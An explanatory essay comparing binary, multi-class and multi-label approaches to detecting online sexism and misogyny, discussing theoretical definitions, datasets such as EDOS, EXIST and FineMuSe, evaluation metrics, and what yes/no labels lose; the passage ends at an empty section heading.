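# Binary, Multi-Class and Multi-Label Classification of Online Sexism and Misogyny: What Each Loses

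## Sexism, misogyny and the three kinds of label

Automated sexism detection is a branch of natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Researchers train models to find posts, mostly on social media, that demean or discriminate against women. Platforms use the models to moderate content, and social scientists use them to measure how common such posts are.

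A model for detecting sexism or misogyny can label each post yes or no (binary classification), assign it exactly one category from a list (multi-class classification), or assign it every category that applies (multi-label classification). Binary classification is the most common choice. In *Divided by discipline?*, Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024) reviewed 45 papers from 2012 to 2022 and found that 32 used binary classification, 22 used multi-class and 4 used multi-label, with some using more than one. They also complain that binary models overlook theory and may fail to capture the more complex forms of sexism. Their complaint combines two claims, that a yes/no label carries too little information about a post and that a detector trained on such labels misses posts it should catch. The first can be true without the second, because yes/no labels can mark all the right posts even if they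 give little information about them.

A woman posted on the Everyday Sexism Project, a website where people describe sexism they have suffered or witnessed, that she had overheard a co-worker say she should be in more team events and photos because she is "pleasing to the eye". Her comment was "Disgusting." Parikh, Abburi and colleagues (2019) built a dataset from the site for *Multi-label Categorization of Accounts of Sexism using a Neural Framework*. They count three types of sexism in this report: hyper-sexualisation (an unwarranted focus on the physical), sexual harassment and a hostile work environment. On its face, though, the remark is a compliment. Whether it counts as sexist, misogynistic or both depends on how those terms are defined, and scholars define them differently.

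### What scholars mean by sexism and misogyny

In *Down Girl*, the philosopher Kate Manne rejects the dictionary definition of misogyny as hatred of women. *Spitting Out the Kool-Aid* (Falbo, 2018), a review of the book, explains that under this definition misogyny would almost never occur, because hardly anyone hates all women or even most of them. A man who loves his mother, for example, would not count as a misogynist.

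Manne defines sexism and misogyny by what they do for a patriarchal society, one in which men hold the dominant positions. In an interview with Cleary (2018), *It Takes Many Kinds to Dismantle a Patriarchal Village*, Manne describes sexism as the ideology that "justifies and rationalizes" that order, and misogyny as the system that "polices and enforces" its norms. A sexist believes that women are naturally worse at mathematics or political leadership, and could in theory learn otherwise. A misogynist wants to keep women out of such fields, wants them to keep providing care and emotional support, and tends to be ready to punish those who refuse. The two usually go together, but a misogynist who is not very sexist will be happy to see a woman in a powerful job as long as she defers to the men above her.

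Falbo objects that an account centred on punishment has trouble explaining the abuse of women who obey every patriarchal norm. Falbo draws a comparison with a crooked police officer who stops some drivers for traffic violations and others just because he can.

People who label posts face a more practical difficulty. Whether a remark enforces a norm depends on who made it, to whom and with what effect, and a single post seldom shows any of that. Partly for this reason, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) decided against sorting posts by the speaker's motive or the effect on the recipient in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, which introduced the EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism) dataset. They use "misogyny" in the older sense of expressions of hate towards women, and chose "sexism" because it also covers subtler abuse and prejudice. Dutta and colleagues found that other computer scientists treat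 the two words as synonyms, or treat misogyny as an intensified form of sexism.

Psychologists also distinguish two kinds of attitude within sexism. In *Hostile and benevolent sexism*, Glick and Fiske argue that sexism is ambivalent, with a hostile and a benevolent side on each of three matters. On power, the hostile attitude is that men should dominate women and the benevolent one is that men should protect them. On the differences between the sexes, the hostile attitude is derogatory towards women and the benevolent one idealises them. On sexuality, hostility coexists with a desire for intimacy. Questionnaires measure the two sides separately. *A Multiple Identity Approach to Gender*, which used one such questionnaire, gives "Women should be cherished and protected by men" as a benevolent item and "Most women interpret innocent remarks as sexist" as a hostile one.

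"Benevolent" describes how the attitude feels to the person who holds it. *An ambivalent alliance* (Glick and Fiske, 2001) reports that hostile and benevolent sexism both predicted gender inequality in a study of more than 15,000 men and women in 19 nations. Compared with men, women consistently rejected hostile sexism but often endorsed benevolent sexism, especially in the most sexist cultures. This is a concern when labels are based on annotators' own opinions, because many people, including women, may see nothing wrong with a benevolently sexist post.

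Two further terms, neosexism and modern sexism, cover prejudice among people who would deny having any. *Neosexism* (Tougas, Brown and colleagues, 1995) proposed a questionnaire for neosexist beliefs. Dutta and colleagues quote the definition of neosexism as a conflict "between egalitarian values and residual negative feelings towards women". People who held such beliefs tended to oppose programmes meant to bring women and minorities into workplaces. *Belief in sexism shift* defines modern sexism, a closely related term, as the denial of structural discrimination against women. On this view, women who have not advanced have only themselves to blame, and no further measures are due. Writers on online sexism do not always distinguish the two terms, which are hard to tell apart in a short post because both often appear as a statement that women already have equality. EDOS puts such statements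 under "prejudiced discussion", a category for posts that deny discrimination or justify sexist treatment.

The "pleasing to the eye" remark fits benevolent sexism well because it is friendly in tone and values a colleague for her looks. The EDOS guidelines have a matching entry, "backhanded gendered compliments", which includes reducing a woman's value to her attractiveness. The remark is not misogyny in the sense of hate, but it plausibly is on Manne's account, which counts commenting on women's bodies within earshot as a form of social control. Even flattering comments count, because the man has made himself the judge. A "misogyny detector" and a "sexism detector" could therefore disagree about this remark even if both work correctly.

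### How researchers make a detector

Sexist posts are too rare for random sampling to work. Kirk and colleagues cite an estimate that all kinds of abuse together could make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of online posts, and sexism is only part of that. They therefore collected posts from places where sexism was likely: Gab, a social network that sets out to protect free speech, including far-right speech, and 24 Reddit forums in the "manosphere", a cluster of anti-feminist communities. They picked 20,000 of these posts using six methods, including keyword searches and scores from existing toxicity models. About 24% of the chosen posts were sexist, far more than a random sample would contain.

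Dutta and colleagues describe earlier work in which models trained on data gathered by keyword were biased towards particular terms and struggled with irony, short posts and subtle sexism. A detector can therefore miss sexist posts solely because of how its training data was collected, however many labels it uses.

Next, annotators read the posts and apply written guidelines. For EDOS, 19 women who had passed a 200-post screening test used guidelines with definitions, examples and edge cases. Three of them labelled each post. If they disagreed on whether a post was sexist, an expert decided. For the finer categories, an expert decided only when no two annotators agreed. The result is the gold label, the single answer that researchers then treat as correct.

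Gold labels are less definitive than the name suggests. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) relabels 1,200 EDOS posts, and the number labelled sexist rises from 299 to 406. Annotators can also be language models. In *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, Gajewska (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 independently label 867 Facebook comments, and a human expert settled their conflicts.

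Finally, the researchers split the posts into training, development and test sets. In EDOS, these contain 14,000, 2,000 and 4,000 posts. Training adjusts the model to fit the gold labels of the training posts. Researchers use the development posts to compare versions of the model and adjust settings. They then score the model on the test posts, whose labels were not used in training.

Detection determines whether a post is sexist, and categorisation determines what kind of sexism it contains. Papers do not always make clear which task they mean. EDOS separates the two, using all 20,000 posts for detection but only the 4,854 sexist ones for its category tasks. *BiaSWE* (2025), a Swedish dataset, follows the same order in its annotation. Experts first decide whether a text is misogynistic, and identify the type of misogyny only if it is. Parikh and colleagues do only categorisation. Every account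 in their data describes sexism, so a model trained on it cannot learn from it how to tell sexist posts from harmless ones, and its score does not measure how many sexist posts it would miss.

Detection also requires deciding what "yes" means. The woman who wrote "Disgusting" was reporting her co-worker's sexism, so her post is a "no" under EDOS's definition of sexist content as abuse directed towards women because of their gender. Dutta and colleagues describe a French project that handled this by separating sexist tweets addressed to a woman, sexist tweets about women, and tweets that report or denounce sexism. In what follows, "yes" means that a post contains or reports sexism.

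### The three sets of possible answers

*K* is the number of categories. The three framings differ in their output space, which is the set of possible answers.

In binary classification, the answer *y* is 0 or 1, with 1 meaning "sexist". In multi-class classification, *y* is one element of {1, 2, …, *K*}, or of {0, 1, …, *K*} if 0 is used for "not sexist". In multi-label classification, the answer is a set *Y*, which can be any subset of {1, 2, …, *K*}, including the empty set. *Y* can also be written as a row of *K* zeros and ones, with a 1 for each category that applies.

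Suppose the list has five categories, all taken from Parikh and colleagues: hyper-sexualisation, sexual harassment, hostile work environment, role stereotyping and threats.

| Framing | Possible answers | How many | The "pleasing to the eye" report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 or 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Multi-class with "not sexist" | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1, 2 or 3, but only one of them |
| Multi-label | any subset of the five | 2⁵ = 32 | {1, 2, 3}, or 11100 |

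There are 32 combinations because each category either applies or doesn't, so each added category doubles the count. Parikh and colleagues used 14 categories in their experiments, which allows 16,384 combinations. Their whole dataset has only 13,023 accounts, so it can't include an example of every combination for a model to learn from.

A typical multi-label model avoids this problem by computing a separate probability for each category, rather than for each combination, and keeping every category with a probability of at least 0.5. A typical multi-class model computes probabilities that must add up to 1 and keeps only the category with the highest. Stronger evidence of harassment therefore lowers the probability of a hostile workplace, even when the post describes both.

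The yes/no label follows from either of the other two kinds. With a multi-label annotation, it is 0 if the set of categories is empty and 1 otherwise. With a multi-class annotation, it comes from merging every class except "not sexist". Gajewska did this with the Polish comments, which had three exclusive labels. There were 377 comments under misogyny, 44 under gender stereotyping and 446 under neutral, so merging the first two labels gives 421 "yes" and 446 "no".

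A coarser label cannot be converted back into a finer one. Someone who has only the 421 cannot tell which 44 were the stereotypes. In the five-category example, a "yes" is compatible with 31 different sets of categories. Knowing only that hyper-sexualisation applies still leaves 16 possible sets, because each of the other four categories may or may not be present. Reducing a set to a single category takes an extra rule, such as "keep the most serious", and two teams with different rules could get different labels from the same annotations.

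Converting categories to yes/no automatically works only if the list covers every form of sexism. A sexist post that fits none of the five categories gets the empty set, which the rule then converts to "not sexist". Parikh and colleagues guard against this with a category called "Other", and Kirk and colleagues aimed for a list that covers every sexist post.

A yes/no label carries less information than a multi-class or multi-label one because it has fewer possible values. That doesn't show that a detector trained on yes/no labels misses more sexist posts, since it could in principle flag every one of them. Finding out whether it misses more takes experiments that score the detectors.

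### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Suppose a test set has 100 posts, 20 of them sexist according to the gold labels. A detector flags 25 posts, 15 of them correctly.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are sexist: 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of sexist posts that the detector flagged: 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The claim about missed posts is a claim about recall. On its own, recall is easy to cheat, since a detector that flags everything scores a perfect 1, so researchers usually report the two together as F1, their harmonic mean:

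F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. With precision 1 and recall 0.1, F1 is about 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. In the same example, the detector left 75 posts unflagged and was right about 70 of them. For the class "not sexist", precision is 70/75, recall is 70/80 and F1 is about 0.90. Macro-F1 is (0.67 + 0.90) / 2, or roughly 0.79.

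Equal weighting is useful when one class is much larger than the other. The EDOS test set has 3,030 posts that are not sexist and 970 that are. A program that labels every post "not sexist" is right 76% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.43, the average of 0.86 on the large class and 0 on the small one. In tasks with more categories, equal weighting gives rare categories a large influence on the score. Threats make up 9% of the sexist posts in that test set, but their F1 counts for a quarter of the macro-F1 on the four-category task. In a multi-label task, researchers compute F1 for each category as if it were a separate yes/no question, then average the results.

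Kappa measures agreement between two annotators, or between an annotator and a model, after a correction for luck. If *p* is the share of posts on which they agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Say two annotators label 100 posts. They agree that 15 are sexist and 75 are not. They disagree on the other 10, and each calls five of those sexist. Their agreement is 90%, but each annotator calls 20% of the posts sexist, so two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, about 0.69.

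Suppose instead that each annotator flags only five posts, and no post is flagged by both. They still agree on 90 posts out of 100, because neither flagged those 90. Chance agreement is now 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero, at −0.05.

Real figures tend to lie between these two. In the Polish project, an expert labelled 100 comments without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.5 matched the expert on 79 of them, with a kappa of 0.60, which implies chance agreement of a little under one half. Grok-4.3 matched on 73, with a kappa of 0.53. Gajewska calls this moderate to substantial agreement and takes it as confirmation that the dataset is reliable. That seems a little generous, since even the better model differed from the expert on about one comment in five.

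## What a yes/no label leaves out

To illustrate the forms of sexism that EDOS covers, Kirk and colleagues give the examples "I'll kill any women that talks back to me" and "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished". A binary detector that works perfectly answers "yes" to both. Critics of binary labels object that this discards a difference people need to know about. Their argument runs as follows:

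1. Sexism takes several forms, which theory distinguishes.
2. A yes/no label gives all of these forms the same output.
3. People who use the output need to know which form a post contains.
4. So the label loses something that matters.

The argument is only about information, so it would hold even for a detector that never missed a sexist post.

### How well the argument holds up

Psychologists and philosophers distinguish several forms of sexism but have not agreed on a list. Kirk and colleagues reviewed seven taxonomies before designing their own and found that no two were the same. One has three main types, drawn from the psychology of benevolent sexism, while another has 23, which reflect the perspective of the people sexism targets. Mangurkar and Stuart (2026), in *Defining and Detecting Online Misogyny*, compared 21 papers from the social sciences and computer science and found no shared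 definition of online misogyny, let alone of its varieties. The distinctions that a yes/no label loses therefore depend on the theory one starts from.

Labelling posts one at a time misses some distinctions, however many categories are available. The social scientists whom Mangurkar and Stuart reviewed treat online misogyny as a system of social control, and locate much of its harm in repeated exposure over time. Someone reading one post in isolation can't see that.

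A yes/no label gives every form of sexism the same output, but a binary dataset doesn't necessarily ignore theory, because the guidelines behind the label can be detailed. The screening test for EDOS annotators covered 11 kinds of sexism, so an EDOS "yes" draws on a detailed account of sexism, even though the label doesn't record which part of that account applied. A dataset with many categories can also have little theory behind it. Mangurkar and Stuart complain of computer scientists who devise ad hoc versions of social-science concepts without involving the people who developed them.

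Many detectors also estimate the probability that a post is sexist before they label it, but ranking posts by this probability would not rank them by seriousness. A crude slur could well get 0.99 and a politely worded threat 0.60.

The weakest step is the claim that users need to know the form of sexism, because this is true of only some users. Kirk and colleagues argue that unexplained verdicts can confuse and anger the people whose posts a platform moderates, and make mistakes harder to challenge. They add that moderators may not trust a tool that gives no reasons. These claims are plausible and motivated EDOS, but Kirk and colleagues did not test them on users or moderators. They did ask their annotators which of the 11 kinds of sexism platforms should prioritise, and whether platforms should remove such posts or partly hide them, but they left the analysis of the answers to future work.

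Mangurkar and Stuart point to the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women, which criminalises some forms of online gender-based violence and which member states must turn into national law by June 2027. A regulator can't tell from a sexism detector's "yes" whether a post belongs to one of those forms. But a woman who wants all sexist posts hidden from her feed doesn't need the categories, and neither does a researcher who only wants to know whether the number of sexist posts is rising.

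Researchers who study a detector's mistakes need category labels, but only in the test data. The sexist posts in the EDOS test set have gold category labels, so Kirk and colleagues could see which kinds of sexism the best yes/no systems tended to miss. For this purpose, it's enough to label a few thousand test posts by category and train on yes/no labels.

### The evidence in the review by Dutta and colleagues

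The review by Dutta and colleagues is the most systematic source for the complaint about binary labels. They looked for English-language papers from 2012 to 2022 that measured sexism or misogyny. Most of their 1,745 initial records came from the publication database Web of Science, and the rest from a preprint server. They used software to group the records by subject, based on titles and abstracts, and kept only the group on detecting hate speech in social media. They set the social-science papers aside because these generally did not attempt automated detection. To check their choice of group, they mapped which key phrases occurred together in it. After adding papers found through citations, they read 97 in full and kept 48.

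The journal version, published in October 2025, covers 48 studies; the preprint by Dutta and colleagues had 45. Thirty-two of the 48 used binary classification, 23 used multi-class and 4 used multi-label, with some using more than one type.

These proportions probably understate the use of finer labels today, because the period covered ends the year before EDOS appeared. The reviewers also generally excluded papers that mainly describe a dataset or a shared task (a competition in which teams build systems for the same data), which is where new sets of categories tend to appear. Half of the 48 studies took their labels from existing datasets, so yes/no labels may be common partly because earlier teams had labelled the data that way.

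A count of how often researchers use binary labels can't show that the labels do harm. Dutta and colleagues complain that binary models "often overlook theoretical nuance", and cite two works, by Parikh and colleagues in 2019 and by Abburi and colleagues in 2021. Neither could test whether binary detectors miss sexist posts. The accounts that Parikh and colleagues used all describe sexism, and Dutta and colleagues note that the data Abburi and colleagues used "focused exclusively on sexist examples". The correct yes/no answer on data like these is always "yes", so a program that gave that answer without reading the posts would score perfectly.

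The two works support the claim that a yes/no label loses information. Dutta and colleagues cite the dataset of Parikh and colleagues to illustrate how several categories of sexism occur together in one person's account, and a single "yes" identifies none of them.

### What goes missing

The most obvious loss is the type of sexism. The sexist posts in EDOS include 443 threats or incitements to harm and 91 backhanded compliments, and all of them get the same yes/no label.

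A yes/no label also leaves out severity, and knowing the type of sexism only partly restores it. A threat is usually worse than a compliment, but a long campaign of insults against one woman may do her more harm than a vague threat to nobody in particular. Dutta and colleagues describe a psychological account of online harassment in which severity depends both on how explicit and repeated the behaviour is and on the recipient's attitudes and sensitivities. The EDOS categories leave out the effect on the recipient, so EDOS users know that a post is a stereotype or an insult but have to judge its severity themselves.

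A yes/no label also doesn't record whom a post targets. In EDOS, an insult about a named politician's gender and a generalisation about all women both count as sexist. EDOS's definition of sexism includes abuse based on gender combined with another identity, such as abuse of Black or Muslim women, but none of its 11 finer categories marks such posts. Mangurkar and Stuart report that existing detectors have been shown to under-detect attacks on women of colour. To check a new detector for the same fault, a researcher needs test posts labelled by target, and labelling more types of sexism would not help.

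A "no" label also loses information, because a post that is not sexist can still be abusive in other ways. EDOS annotators could flag a post as abuse of a group other than women, and by majority vote they flagged 2,098 of the 15,146 posts in the "not sexist" class. About one in seven posts in that class is therefore racist, antisemitic or otherwise abusive.

A yes/no label also leaves out tone. Benevolent and hostile sexism get the same label, although benevolent sexism may be harder for a reader to notice. Nor does the label record irony or humour, which occur in both sexist and non-sexist content. *Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2026) introduced FineMuSe, a dataset of 828 short Spanish-language videos whose annotators marked irony and humour separately from sexism. One of the paper's examples of non-sexist irony is a mock warning to parents not to let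 a son play with dolls. The dataset has 10 ironic videos that are sexist and 23 that are not, so irony is, if anything, more common there among people who make fun of sexism.

Finally, a yes/no label doesn't record what a post's author was trying to do. A man who makes a sexist remark, the woman who tells others about it and the stranger who condemns it may use nearly the same words. Datasets define "yes" in conflicting ways, so some would give all three posts the same label and others wouldn't.

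### What the label keeps

Critics of yes/no labels tend to say little about their advantages. Yes/no labels are simple to use, because an annotator answers a single question and doesn't need to remember a long list of categories. De Grazia and colleagues, who favour finer labels, concede that annotators may suffer from information overload when there are many categories and subcategories. Annotators using yes/no labels also don't have to force a post into a category that doesn't fit. Mangurkar and Stuart criticise the reporting forms on major platforms because women who report abuse have to pick from predetermined options that don't reflect what happened to them. Their complaint is about forms, but a detector with the same options would have the same problem.

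A second advantage of a binary label is that it keeps all the sexist examples in one class. A binary detector can learn from all 3,398 sexist posts in the EDOS training set. Kirk and colleagues also divide these posts into 11 kinds, which average 309 posts each, but some have far fewer, such as backhanded compliments (64) and condescending explanations or advice (47). Dutta and colleagues describe a similar problem with a misogyny dataset by Guest and colleagues, in which only 8.1% of the entries were misogynistic and only those could help a model learn the categories.

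The advantage is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because merging categories makes the class larger without adding examples of its rarest types. The largest groups in the EDOS training set are derogatory descriptions of women (717 posts), aggressive attacks (673) and casual gendered slurs (637). A model may learn little from posts like these about recognising a belittling compliment.

The third advantage of a yes/no answer is that a platform can act on it directly. Mangurkar and Stuart acknowledge that moderation systems must make rapid, automated decisions about huge numbers of posts, and that social-science definitions based on function and context are hard to apply at that speed. A platform that can only leave a post up or take it down needs a yes/no answer whatever labels its detector uses. With finer labels, someone has to write the rule that turns categories into actions.

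A yes/no label guides action only as well as its definition of "yes" fits that action. If "yes" includes women's reports of harassment, a platform that deletes every post labelled "yes" will delete those reports along with the harassment.

### When a report or a criticism counts as "yes"

EXIST (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks), a series of shared tasks that has run since 2021, includes a yes/no task for tweets. A tweet gets a "yes" if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz et al., 2025), so the label doesn't separate sexist tweets from reports or criticism of sexism. One example in *Overview of EXIST 2025* is a tweet by someone who dozed off on the subway and woke to find a man's hand on her leg.

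The broad definition suits some purposes. EXIST 2025's *Why EXIST?* describes social networks as the main platforms for social complaint and activism, and mentions movements such as #8M and #Time'sUp. A researcher studying the kinds of sexism women encounter would lose much of the evidence by excluding posts in which women describe it.

Unlike EXIST, EDOS counts only abuse of women as sexist, and Kirk and colleagues treat criticism of sexism as "not sexist". In their error analysis, they inspected 100 test posts that all ten of the best yes/no systems had got wrong, and set aside 24 because the gold label was wrong. Of the remaining 76, the systems had flagged 24 that were not sexist under EDOS's definition. Counter-speech, meaning posts that speak out against sexism, was a common pattern among these. One such post complained that women always have to put on a show for men to keep men from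 attacking them. Under EXIST's definition, the systems would have been right to flag it.

FineMuSe also classes reports and criticism of sexism as "non-sexist", but it labels them separately. De Grazia and colleagues use two labels for non-sexist videos: counter-speech, which opposes or critiques sexist behaviour, and reported sexism, which recounts a sexist situation in the first or third person. A video can have both labels or neither. In one example of reported sexism, a woman describes how a man isolated her until she had lost her athletics team and her friends and become a housewife.

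The "pleasing to the eye" remark is classified differently under the three definitions. The table applies the published definitions to three versions of the remark, even though the EXIST definition used here is for tweets and FineMuSe's is for videos. No annotator assigned any of the table's entries.

| Who is posting | EXIST | EDOS | FineMuSe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The co-worker, who says she should be in more photos because she is "pleasing to the eye" | yes | yes | yes |
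| The woman, who repeats what he said and adds "Disgusting" | yes | no | no (reported sexism, probably also counter-speech) |
| A stranger, who writes that firms should stop choosing women for photos by their looks | yes | no | no (counter-speech) |

The EDOS "no" for the woman's post is inferred from the definition. All three definitions give the same result for the co-worker but different results for the people who object to him, so a detector that flagged the woman's post would be correct by EXIST's standard and wrong by the other two.

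The disagreement also shows that yes/no labelling still requires annotators to judge intention. EDOS does not divide sexism by the speaker's motive, but to decide that a post is counter-speech, an annotator must judge whether its author endorses or rejects the sexist idea in it. Annotators make that judgement only when choosing between yes and no, and the EDOS labels do not record it.

### EXIST's intention labels

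EXIST does keep a record, in a second task called source intention. Plaza and colleagues divide the tweets with a "yes" into three classes that exclude each other:

- **Direct:** the author writes something sexist or incites sexism. Their example is a tweet that says a woman needs only love and a full fridge, in return for "her services".
- **Reported:** the author shares a sexist situation that she or other women suffered, as in the tweet about the hand on the subway.
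- **Judgemental:** the author condemns sexist situations or behaviour. In their example, the author remarks that the woman was "as usual" the one who quit her job for the family's welfare.

With these labels, a moderator can act on direct posts and leave the rest alone, while a researcher can study the reports separately. The labels recover much of the information lost in the broad "yes", but not all of it.

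The classes still exclude each other, but real posts can combine them. The woman who wrote "Disgusting" both reported a remark and condemned it. Under EXIST's scheme an annotator has to choose one class, and two careful annotators could choose differently. EXIST can preserve such a split as a soft label, the share of annotators who chose each class. If half chose "reported" and half "judgemental", each class gets 0.5.

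Choosing a class also depends on inferring the author's attitude from a few words. The tweet about quitting a job is judgemental if "as usual" is a complaint, but a reader who saw the same sentence on an account that praises traditional families might take it as approval. Kirk and colleagues avoided motive because of this difficulty, and the EXIST labels do not remove it.

For memes and TikTok videos, Plaza and colleagues offer only the direct and judgemental classes. Neither fits well when a woman describes her own harassment on TikTok without commenting on it. "Judgemental" is closer, but it groups her account with videos that criticise sexism.

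The way EXIST scores systems also creates a problem for using them in moderation. Plaza and colleagues hold that a suitable measure should treat confusing "not sexist" with a sexist class as a worse error than confusing two sexist classes with each other. Mistaking a critic's post for a direct sexist one is therefore the lighter error. For a platform that deletes direct posts, though, it is among the worst mistakes, because it silences a person for objecting to sexism. A high score on the intention task doesn't guarantee that such mistakes are rare.

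CLEF's *EXIST*, the host conference's description of the newest edition (2026), still lists a source intention task alongside a yes/no task for memes and videos. The yes/no question is whether an item contains "sexist expressions or behaviours". Read literally, this could include a video that quotes a sexist remark to condemn it, so the intention labels are still needed.

### Different targets, and what happens in a pooled dataset

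Datasets also differ in who can be the target of sexism. EDOS covers only abuse of women. EXIST defines sexism as prejudice based on sex or gender, which could affect anyone, but its five categories are mostly about women and feminism. De Grazia and colleagues include LGBTQ+ people and have a category for discrimination based on sexual orientation or gender identity. One of their examples is a video that calls Spain's "trans law" an attack on democracy. A post that insults gay men would be labeled sexist under their definition but not under EDOS's.

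Definitions also differ in smaller ways. Dutta and colleagues quote Guest and colleagues' definition of misogyny, which includes abuse of "a closely-related gendered group", such as feminists. In its guidelines for a German-language dataset, the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI) uses "sexist" as shorthand for comments that are sexist, misogynist or both. Someone who sees only the yes/no labels can't tell which of these definitions they follow.

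This causes trouble when researchers pool datasets to get more training examples. Pooling yes/no labels is tempting because even datasets with quite different categories usually have them, or they are easy to derive. Kirk and colleagues pooled datasets to help them choose posts for EDOS. They took English posts about women from seven existing datasets, including the 2021 edition of EXIST. They acknowledged that the definitions were inconsistent, and unified the labels by keeping only the top-level distinction between posts that were sexist or misogynist and posts that were neither. A model trained on 90% of the pooled posts reached a macro-F1 of 80% on the other 10%.

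That score doesn't show that the inconsistencies were harmless. The test posts came from the same seven datasets in the same proportions, so they contained the same contradictions as the training posts. A model could do well by learning to recognise a post's source dataset from its vocabulary or format, and applying that dataset's definition. Such a model would have no consistent definition to apply to posts from elsewhere. The consequences for EDOS were limited, because the pooled model only helped to select 4,000 of the 20,000 posts, and human annotators labelled all of them afresh.

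Suppose a team trains a detector on a pool of EXIST tweets and EDOS posts. Two similar posts, in which women complain about comments on their looks, are labelled "yes" in one source and "no" in the other. A detector that judges posts by their content alone cannot match both labels. If the pool has equal numbers of such posts from each source, the detector can get at most about half of them right. It will look unreliable on complaints about sexism because the two sources label them differently.

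Kirk and colleagues did not measure how much this matters in practice, but there is indirect evidence that labels don't carry over well between projects. Dutta and colleagues report that when Samory and colleagues re-annotated older data, they confirmed only about 60% of the "sexist" labels. Dutta and colleagues also cite Arango and colleagues, who found that leading methods performed significantly worse when replicated across several datasets. Different definitions are one possible cause of that drop, but the datasets may also differ in platform, topic and style.

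Finer labels make it possible to resolve some of these conflicts. A team that prefers the narrow definition can keep "yes" for EXIST's direct tweets and change the reported and judgemental ones to "no". A team that prefers the broad definition can count FineMuSe's reported sexism and counter-speech as "yes". If it wants only sexism against women, it can also remove the videos whose sole category is discrimination against LGBTQ+ people, although a few of those may concern women too. EDOS can't be converted to the broad definition this way because its "not sexist" class has no label for reports or criticism. Somebody would have to read 15,146 posts to find them.

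## Whether yes/no labels make detectors miss subtle sexism

Critics of yes/no labels also claim that detectors trained on them miss subtle sexism. If a detector misses the co-worker's "pleasing to the eye" remark, the label format may be to blame. A model with a single "sexist" class can classify most of its training examples correctly by learning to spot slurs and insults, and may never learn to recognise belittling compliments. But the definition of sexism may also be at fault. If the guidelines count only hostility as sexist, annotators will have labelled such remarks "no", and the detector will have been trained to do the same. Or the researchers may have collected their posts by searching for slurs, which turns up few compliments.

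Detectors' failure to catch subtle sexism would be a reason to give up yes/no labels only if the label format caused it. A team can fix narrow guidelines by rewriting them, or a narrow dataset by collecting more varied posts, and still label every post yes or no.

To test the label format alone, researchers would train the same model twice on the same posts with the same definition of sexism, once with yes/no labels and once with categories, and count the subtle posts each version missed. Researchers seem not to have run exactly this test, but several have run parts of it.

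### Changing the definition and the data

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, examined the definition of sexism and the data, but kept to yes/no detectors. They took their definition from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexist attitudes. After removing duplicates and items tied to one country, religion or sex, they had 764 statements, 536 sexist and 228 not. Five crowdworkers judged each statement, and the majority agreed with the questionnaires on 743. Most of the 21 exceptions expressed benevolent sexism or sexism against men, so human readers have some of the same trouble as detectors.

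From 91 of the sexist statements they derived a codebook with four kinds of sexist content:

- rules about how women or men should behave
- stereotypes and comparisons between the sexes
- endorsements of inequality
- denials that inequality exists, or rejections of feminism

Questionnaires measure opinions, so these categories would miss a tweet that just calls a woman a gendered slur. Samory and colleagues therefore had annotators judge phrasing separately from content, and counted a tweet as sexist if either was sexist.

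They then had crowdworkers relabel samples from two older Twitter datasets. Waseem and Hovy had gathered the first by keyword, and its sexist tweets were mostly hostile. Jha and Mamidi had gathered the second by searching for phrases and hashtags typical of benevolent sexism. The crowdworkers judged only 278 of 678 supposedly hostile tweets (41%) and 183 of 678 supposedly benevolent ones (27%) to be sexist. The figure of about 60% that Dutta and colleagues give for confirmed labels is for a new set of tweets, which Samory and colleagues collected by searching for "call me sexist but".

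Many of the rejected tweets were rude without being sexist, such as one hoping that a woman on television would be hit by a bus. The older labels therefore seem to have been too broad rather than too narrow. Among 678 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled neither sexist nor racist, the crowdworkers judged only 8 to be sexist. The two datasets covered a narrow range of sexism, though. Stereotypes were most common, followed by rules about behaviour, and tweets that endorsed or denied inequality were rarer. A detector trained on this data would have few examples of the rarer kinds to learn from, whatever labels it used.

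Samory and colleagues asked crowdworkers to change sexist tweets as little as possible so that they were no longer sexist, in order to test what detectors had learned. For example, "women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually not as tall as men". A detector that relies on the words "women" and "men" will flag both sentences, even though only the first is sexist.

The simplest detector tested adds up a weight for each word. Its macro-F1 was around 90% on the older data, but fell below 70% when edited tweets replaced the harmless ones in the test set. The weights help explain the drop. One of the strongest signs that a tweet was not sexist was the name "Kat", which belonged to a television host whom many people had insulted in non-sexist ways. Even a program that flagged every tweet with a gendered word, such as "mother" or "waitress", reached 73% on the older data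 with its original labels.

The edited test sets kept the sexist tweets and changed only the harmless ones, so the drop in score reflects false alarms, not missed sexism. Two other results are more relevant to missed posts.

In the first, Samory and colleagues used edited tweets for half of the harmless examples in the training data. Detectors trained on this data caught between 1% and 10% more of the original sexist tweets, depending on the dataset. The labels were still yes or no and the training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the choice of examples.

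The second result comes from testing the detectors on the questionnaire statements, most of which are politely worded. The word-weight detector scored only 42% when trained on the older datasets' original labels, and did better with every training set that used the new codebook. The best detector overall was BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples. It reached 63% when trained on all the sources combined plus edited tweets, which is still poor, since guessing would get about 50% on balanced classes. The statements' academic wording is only part of the problem, because detectors trained on the statements themselves reached just 72%.

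Samory and colleagues also found that BERT did worse on tweets that had divided the crowdworkers, on sexist tweets from the benevolent dataset and on endorsements of inequality. Their experiments show that yes/no detectors can catch more or less sexism depending on the data and the definition of sexism used. They could also have trained detectors on the four categories but left that to future work, so they did not test the effect of the label format.

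### The posts that the best EDOS systems missed

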